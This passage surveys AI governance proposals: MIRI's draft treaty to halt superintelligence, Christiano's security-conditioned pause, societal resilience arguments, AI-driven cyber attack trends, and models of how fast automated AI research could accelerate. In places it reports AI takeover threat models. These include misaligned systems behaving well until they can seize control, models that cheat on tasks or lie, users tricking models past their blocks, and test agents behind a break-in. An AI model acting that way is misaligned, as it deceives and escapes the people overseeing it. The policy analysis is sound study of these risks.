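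The main disadvantage is that developers would depend on the kind of progress that is harder to make safe. They might have to learn to align systems whose reasoning people can't read much earlier than under Plan A. Better software would also leak to covert projects. Davidson would reduce this with stronger security, and would favour algorithms that work only at very large scale or run badly on the chips a covert project would probably have. He is not sure that his version is safer, and he suspects the Project isn't sure that its own is.

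### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story to test the plan. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it recommends that anyone with a proposal write a detailed, plausible account of a world in which the proposal makes things better. Writing this account tends to reveal problems with the proposal. For example, someone writing a policy paper can state that companies will pause when their AI becomes dangerous, but in a month-by-month story they also have to decide who notices the danger, what the rival does during the pause, and how the president responds when the test results are unclear.

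In *AI 2040*, the American government follows the Project's advice, but other governments act in what the Project considers their own interests, which includes trying to cheat. The Project is recommending that the plan be adopted and predicting what would happen next. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which were included for realism. Another weakness of the method is that the people who designed the plan also decide how everyone in the story reacts to it.

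Publishing the story lets outsiders find what the writers missed. Davidson's calculations and Kokotajlo's regret about the missing domestic rules both came from such criticism. Kokotajlo also wants officials to play war games in which somebody tries to make the plan fail. His example is Japan's rehearsal of its 1942 attack on Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The officer's superiors dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know about the attack, then lost the real battle in much the same way.

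## Halting the development of superintelligence

Under Plan A, AI would match top human experts by 2035. People who want a halt think that would already be too dangerous. They want governments everywhere to stop the development of more capable AI until there is very good evidence that going further is safe, which could take decades.

### Why a head start might not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four other MIRI researchers including Scher and Abecassis, contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

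The argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands those numbers well enough to give the system a particular goal. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compares this to growing an organism. Today's systems already do things nobody asked for. If developers keep growing more capable systems this way, he expects them to have "weird alien drives" and to rearrange the world to suit those drives, killing people as a side effect. An AI might also kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor.

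Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will solve this in time, because they have not yet solved easier problems. Users can trick leading models into giving answers that developers try to block, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Today's failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Many researchers give much lower odds. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

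The treaty proposal argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments impose strict rules on far smaller risks, for example in nuclear power. This is a strong argument against racing, but someone who accepts it might still prefer Plan A if they thought that plan would reduce the risk almost as much while giving up less. The case for a halt also needs a reason to think that milder measures would fail.

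Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but because nobody knows how long alignment will take, they want governments to be prepared to wait much longer.

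The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, attracted much broader support, with tens of thousands of signatories. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories did not have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, since someone who mainly fears unemployment or dictatorship could want the same conditions. Unlike MIRI's draft, the Statement does not describe how a ban would work.

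### MIRI's draft agreement

Under Article I, each country promises not to develop superintelligence, to prevent anyone on its territory from developing it, and to avoid work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the treaty treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

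Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body manages the details. Its director can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Article IV limits training according to the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and Article V limits the size of unregistered chip clusters.

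| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Illegal |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

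Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. They set the upper limit slightly below the scale of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models above the limit but could not retrain them extensively. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it considered safe.

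Countries would have 120 days to find and register their chip clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a prohibited model on it would be impractical. According to the paper, intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but it is uncertain whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 would probably be difficult.

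Under Article VI, factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips all the way to a declared facility. Countries outside the agreement would normally get none, which would give them a reason to join. Article VII provides for continuous monitoring of the chips, and operators would have to switch off any whose use inspectors could not verify.

Article VIII restricts research because better algorithms would eventually make the limits on compute useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ five years from now, which sixteen H100s could perform in three days. Progress can also come in jumps, and by one estimate the transformer provided about two years' worth at once.

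The restrictions would cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training AI across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Article IX requires each country to penalise illegal research. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top companies have only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. This argument has weakened since 2025, because AI now does a growing share of the research.

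Article X protects whistleblowers, including by offering them asylum, and allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. The Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, but doing so would look suspicious.

If one country suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused five days to explain itself. The Council can then call for sanctions or make the country give up chips. If that fails, Article XII allows "drastic actions", including pre-emptive ones, which countries would justify as self-defence. This creates some of the same danger of escalation as Hendrycks's deterrence strategy, though inspections and written limits would make misunderstandings less likely.

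### The costs and the way out

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft has drawbacks. The world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor data centres and researchers. But Scher and colleagues think that continuing on the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it.

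One proposal is to lift the halt once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to take development further, and they might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Experts could argue for years about whether the world had met these conditions, and either the United States or China could veto a relaxation.

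The draft may already need stricter rules. It was written in 2025, when existing models did not seem capable of greatly advancing AI research, so it focuses on preventing the training of new ones. It warns that if AI could automate much of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were doing, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible. AI companies are now much closer to that level of automation.

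### Christiano's conditional pause

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback, has called for a more limited stop. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that the industry was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them much.

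Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. If a company noticed halfway through an intelligence explosion that its AI was becoming dangerous, it would want to stop, but stopping would do much less good if China had already stolen the AI. Better security would make the company freer to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the condition more broadly, with the pause lasting until both security and alignment are ready.

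A pause that depended only on security could end much sooner than MIRI's halt, because outside experts can test a company's security by trying to break in. There is no comparable test of whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The plan he describes relies on AI systems to find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

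MIRI's researchers call a similar plan an "irresponsible gamble" because early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and systems that could might be too dangerous to trust. If the researchers are right, better security would make it easier to stop again later but would not make it safe to continue.

Christiano's pause could at least start quickly, because a few companies could begin it themselves. Governments would first have to negotiate and approve MIRI's draft, and would then have another four months to register their chips. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He says he has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built that year likely to turn out well.

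### Plan S and the risk of collapse

The AI Futures Project lists a halt, which it calls Plan S, as one of four alternatives to Plan A. In its version, AI progress slows at least tenfold, and research on better algorithms becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Lifland is most sympathetic to a version that stops progress for at least three to five years. Developers would then move towards expert-level AI and eventually superintelligence, but much more slowly than under Plan A. He considers this much better than racing or sabotage.

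Lifland still prefers Plan A, mainly because he doubts that a deal would last. He puts the chance that an international slowdown or pause would collapse or become much less effective within five years at roughly 35% to 40%, with a wide margin of error. If that risk stayed the same in every five-year period, a deal would have a 5% to 8% chance of staying effective for 30 years, though it might become more stable as countries got used to it. Larsen says such deals often break down in his team's war games, but war games are weak evidence about what governments would do.

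If a deal collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time using increasingly capable AI to study alignment. Under a halt, they would have had only older systems, so they would probably have made less progress before the race resumed. Lifland also suspects, though he isn't confident, that a halt would be more likely to collapse, because better AI could help develop technology that makes a deal more stable.

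Supporters of a halt reply that expert-level AI might be too dangerous to use, or might not be very good at the hardest parts of alignment. They also think a halt is easier to get right than Plan A, under which regulators would have to keep deciding how much more capability was safe while companies pressed for more, and one bad decision could be fatal. Lifland agrees that simplicity is the main advantage of a halt.

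A collapse might also do less harm if the halt had kept chips scarce, because the racers would not have the compute built up under Plan A. MIRI's draft allows the Council to limit chip production for this purpose but doesn't require it to.

The choice between a halt and Plan A therefore depends heavily on how much trustworthy alignment work expert-level AI could do. If it could do most of what is needed, a halt would waste time that might run out, but if people could not trust its work, Plan A would add danger for little benefit.

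Other critics worry that a halt would never end. wolajacy argues that once investment dried up, only gradually improving computer chips would still advance AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. She compares it to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. A long slump in investment would also make it harder to restart the race if the deal collapsed.

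### Dismantling chip production

Some people propose making a halt harder to reverse by dismantling the industry that makes AI chips. Governments would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines those factories depend on. They would also break up the teams that know how to build them. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines, so governments would have few places to shut down.

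Scher and colleagues say that if the chip industry were dismantled, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence requires, which would give others time to intervene. They left dismantling out of their draft because they think inspectors can track chips and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Dismantling the industry would also affect much more than AI, since some of the same manufacturing processes produce smartphone chips.

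The idea appeals to some of the people behind Plan A, but they worry about secret stockpiles of chips. In a world without chip factories, a government with 100,000 hidden chips might have the most powerful AI project anywhere, whereas under Plan A it would be far behind everyone else. If its researchers made their algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040, they could be a few years away from automating AI research. But it would be hard to hide that many chips in one place, since MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a site a tenth as large.

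### Waiting for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to rule out superintelligence forever. They hope people could use a long halt to enhance human intelligence, and that smarter researchers would have a better chance of solving alignment. Larsen is also sympathetic to waiting for human enhancement, if a deal could last long enough.

Enhancing human intelligence would probably take a long time. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, even supporters of enhancement doubted that brain implants would help much, and one said that gene editing in adults needed major breakthroughs. They were more hopeful about selecting or editing embryos. One enthusiast thought this was very likely to raise intelligence by two standard deviations (30 IQ points), and another thought it could work within two decades.

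Even if they are right, the children would need another 20 years or so to grow up and learn the subject, so the halt would have to last about 40 years. If the rate of collapse stayed at what Lifland expects for the first five years, the halt would have a 2% to 3% chance of lasting that long. Even if the deal were secure, he would eventually resume development because of the other dangers of waiting, probably within 30 to 100 years.

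### Banning research publications

Plan A would make almost all AI research public, while MIRI's draft would require countries to stop anyone from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research. Some supporters of a halt would go further and make it illegal to start an AI company or train as an AI researcher.

Some people fear that someone will discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects the next big advance to come from people experimenting with small models and posting the results online. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch, far too many for inspectors to watch.

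Kokotajlo's team replies that restricting what researchers can tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and companies' claims about safety. The team is open to such restrictions if they become politically possible and someone finds a way to limit this harm.

Scientists and governments have restricted dangerous research before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when a private citizen comes up with it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because much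 of the knowledge is already public and far more people have access to computers than to plutonium.

One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, limits on chips would make most published discoveries much less dangerous, and a publication ban would matter mainly for the remaining 10%. That share could include the kind of discovery Byrnes fears, but regulators would have trouble recognising it before someone published it.

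## Preparing society for rapid change

Treaties, sabotage and halts aim to control how AI develops. A government can also prepare its own society for the changes AI may bring, for example by securing hospital computers or stockpiling protective equipment, and it doesn't need a rival's consent to do so.

Two pairs of researchers recommend preparing society for AI, but they disagree about how quickly it will bring change. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of Forethought, think AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade, which would be too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, and think investing in defences would handle its dangers better than restricting AI companies.

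### A century in a decade

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of research AI could do grows much faster. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, developers were cutting the compute needed to run a model of a given capability about tenfold each year, and increasing the compute available to run models about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let them run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. Once AI does as much as people do, total effort will grow at close to AI's rate.

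A tenfold increase in research effort would not make progress ten times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, to keep up the pace as discoveries get harder. Over ten years, the total increase is:

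21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

In their cautious scenario, companies can't scale up training any further and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (One passage in the paper says ten billion, but the annual rate and the paper's own table both give ten million.)

Research also requires laboratories, and some experiments take years no matter how clever the scientists are. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. That figure is a guess, but it is still only a thousandth of the increase in their cautious scenario. In a footnote, they try a harsher model in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for experiments. Technology then grows by about 20% a year, only slightly more than the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up, and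 they concede that the case is no longer clear. They still think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. The decade would begin soon after AI matched human research effort, and progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics that don't depend on slow experiments.

If a century of change were compressed into a decade, people would not think any faster. Had the last century happened at that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the American side had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

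### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how well people handle it could significantly affect how good the future is. They count an effect as significant if it is at least 0.1% of the difference in value between human extinction and the best future people could achieve. The table lists eight of their challenges.

| Grand challenge | Example | Reason to prepare early |
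|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems behave well until they can seize control | It could happen before anyone has an aligned superintelligence |
| Destructive technologies | One large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person alive | The weapons may arrive before superintelligent help does |
| Concentration of power | A dictator's robot army never refuses an order | A coup could come early and be hard to reverse |
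| Lock-in of values | A regime staffs the state with copies of one loyal AI | The first choices could last indefinitely |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies train possibly conscious AI to deny that it is conscious | Early laws and habits set precedents |
| Space governance | One country or company claims most of the solar system's resources | Governments are already discussing new rules |
| Competitive pressures | Reckless countries outgrow careful ones | Agreements take years to negotiate |
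| Disrupted public reasoning | AI produces persuasive arguments for any falsehood | AI may distort debate before it can help to protect it |

The other two are abundance, because growing wealth might reach only a few people, and whatever nobody has thought of yet.

Some people who expect superintelligence think that alignment is the only one of these problems worth working on now. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, making the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. They see little point in people searching for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster, or in preparing much for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late.

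But other problems may arise before superintelligence can help. Someone could stage a coup with the help of a moderately capable AI. Any superintelligence developed later would work for the leaders of the coup, who would not use it to restore democracy.

Sometimes the opportunity to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. Countries are now setting the first rules on autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on space by about 2027; the last significant one was nearly 60 years old when they wrote. Another reason to start early is that elections and treaty negotiations take time, even with superintelligent advisers.

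Countries racing to build superintelligence can gain by agreeing to share the prize, but only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to agree. Suppose that China has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence first and controlling everything, and the United States has an 80% chance. Because the prize is so large, China should prefer a guaranteed fifth of it to a one-in-five chance of the whole, and the United States should prefer a guaranteed four fifths to a gamble that might leave it with nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make the winner's promise to share credible, and Aschenbrenner's offer to China faces the same difficulty.

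### Slow change and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. A better model has little effect until companies build products with it and other organisations rearrange their work around those products, a process that took decades with electricity. They conclude that society will have time to notice problems and adjust.

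They want policy to focus on resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences and bans on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI companies can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A scammer and an honest marketing firm might ask for the same persuasive email. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud regardless of who wrote the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into defenses like these.

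They also think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would fail suddenly. Much of the knowledge needed to build AI is already public, and as training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep others from using it. If everyone relied on a few companies' models, one flaw could expose them all. If someone stole or leaked a model, a society that had counted on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

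Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. They argue that people would discover a badly misaligned system early, because an AI system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before people trust it with important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument, since OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible and nobody had yet trusted them with anything important. Slow adoption gives little protection against a system that can do damage before its release. It also may not slow automated AI research much, because an AI company can use a new model internally before the rest of the economy adopts it.

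Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified and partly revised their position. In September 2025, their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stressed that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that resilience matters for gradual harms as well as catastrophes. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal at all. He largely accepted their economic argument but thought AI's risks might justify extraordinary government action.

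Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so their argument that economic change will be slow offers no reassurance about misuse. They also say that AI might give attackers the advantage for a time, as early internet worms did, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. They still oppose strict limits on access, which they think could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months.

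In July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI starting to improve itself. Narayanan thinks people should take that possibility seriously. In November, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation that will study it. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

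### Measures both camps support

In biology, both camps want defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that besides instructions, a bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases. They expect technological progress to make DNA synthesis cheaper and bioweapons easier to build, so screening may become less effective. Protective suits would still work, but factories need time to make them.

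Both camps also want governments to plan before an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on an event that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such a marker, each advance might look too small to justify a response. If the event never happens, governments lose little by having planned for it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. The auditing and emergency powers that Chan and colleagues propose would serve the same purpose.

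MacAskill and Moorhouse especially emphasize better public reasoning, because it would help with most of the other challenges, including unforeseen ones. They want developers to build AI that checks claims and makes forecasts, and governments to let officials who handle sensitive information use the best models. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen the free press and teach people more about AI, but they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

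Another shared idea is to develop defensive uses of AI first and give defenders early access to new models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short delay before release could help defenders prepare. A short head start matters little if AI takes decades to change society, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting AI's help with a problem even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable during an intelligence explosion.

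MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest making the explosion itself less sudden, for example by starting it sooner. If developers find better algorithms now, fewer will remain for AI to discover quickly later. Someone who expects alignment to take many years would object that this leaves less time to work on it.

### Whether cyber defence is keeping pace

Computer security is the first large test of these ideas. Defenders have some natural advantages, since they can use AI to search their own systems for flaws and can see code that attackers can't. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some flaws. Those tools were freely available, and defenders came to rely on them.

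Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI finding flaws.

Large software producers have fixed flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in its core in a single month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

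Others are further behind. Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed only about 4%, though the list may lag behind the repairs.

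Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known flaws, and that share has barely changed. But the number of known flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has too, from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400.

In early November, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but one break-in at a shared supplier can also produce many reports.

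The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses behind the British attacks were new. Attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or with AI access bought from illegal resellers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary security measures still work and that limits on access are easy to get around. It also shows that many organisations had neglected those security measures. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

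The weak point is often the delay between the release of a fix and its installation. In a hypothetical example, a hospital updates its computers once a month, and attackers need a month to learn to exploit a flaw after the software company publishes a fix, so the hospital always updates in time. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for an average of two weeks after each fix is published.

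The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. It gave this advice on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

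So far, companies with large security teams are keeping up best with attacks. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are in more danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor want public money to pay for AI-assisted testing of these institutions' systems. Even with unlimited help finding flaws, a hospital would need staff who could install fixes without interrupting patient care.

### If a misaligned superintelligence arrives

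MacAskill and Moorhouse do not dispute that a misaligned takeover would make their other challenges irrelevant. Resilience helps a society recover from harm, but no society can recover from a permanent loss of control. Stockpiled masks and rehearsed emergency plans would do little against an opponent that could anticipate them and attack in other ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defences they recommend against criminals would also protect people from misaligned AI. This depends on their belief that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are right, people could use monitoring and access controls to contain a misaligned system. But a much more capable AI might find a flaw that no person or weaker AI had noticed.

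Preparation could help more against the less capable AI systems that come first than against later ones. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet by hijacking computers. That would be harder if more computers had up-to-date software, and a failed attempt would give governments clear evidence of the danger while they could still act.

Some resilience measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of open models, more competition between developers and more regulators. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases.

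## How soon and how fast: the evidence on timing

Emergency plans, treaties and last-minute pauses all take time to organise. The time available depends on when AI takes over AI research and how quickly it improves afterwards. A company might automate its research in 2027 and still need ten years to reach superintelligence, or automate it in 2032 and get there within months.

### A model of the feedback loop

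Researchers often summarise the loop with a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality is how much a company can do with a given amount of compute, so when it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability on the same chips. Cumulative research effort is all the work that people and AI systems have ever put into improving the software.

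Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r), because the easier ideas have gone. So:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much research as the last, and a workforce twice the size finishes it in about 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and about 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, it takes twice as much research and the same amount of time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

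| r | Second doubling | Total for 5 doublings (32-fold improvement) | Total for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 2½ years | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 5 years | 27 years |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.794 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 6 months, the total time can never exceed 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months, however many doublings there are. Progress would eventually stop, since no program can be infinitely efficient, but it could go a long way first.

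Estimating r requires counting how many times software quality and research effort have each doubled, and both counts are uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain in software quality on a small scale. They trained models on different combinations of public model designs and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

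If those gains multiply, software improved about 44-fold in six years, or five and a half doublings. If cumulative research effort doubled every year, r was about 0.9. If it doubled every 18 months, r was about 1.4. A modest disagreement about how to count research effort can therefore change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion.

Much of the better data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it more carefully. If AI researchers could improve only model designs, the relevant gain would be 3.7-fold, or 1.9 doublings, and r would be below 0.5 on either count. They could probably improve data filtering too, since that is also software work. The experiment covered only pretraining, and much recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows it.

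### Whether experiments would hold AI back

The model above assumes research is only thinking. AI researchers also run experiments, and a company with a million new researchers and the same number of chips would have a long queue of experiments waiting to run.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which researchers and experimental compute matter equally. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41. In the model above, each doubling would then take 12% longer than the last for a company with r at 1.5, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

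Better software could relieve the compute shortage, though. If each doubling of software quality also halves the compute an experiment uses, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the threshold for an explosion falls back to 1. This is plausible for small experiments, but less so for tests of whether an idea works in the largest models, because companies keep making those models larger.

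AI could also get more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The fastest takeoffs in its simulations usually happen because taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In other simulations, the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips. Based partly on these simulations, Lifland gave a 30% chance in December 2025 that superintelligence would arrive within a year of coding being fully automated, and a 60% chance within three years.

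The best evidence on taste comes from *TasteVal* (October 2026), in which Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

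If the result carried over to a whole company's research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. But someone had already chosen the eight tasks and decided how to score them. A research director has to decide which problems are worth a year of the company's compute, and may not find out for months whether the choice was right.

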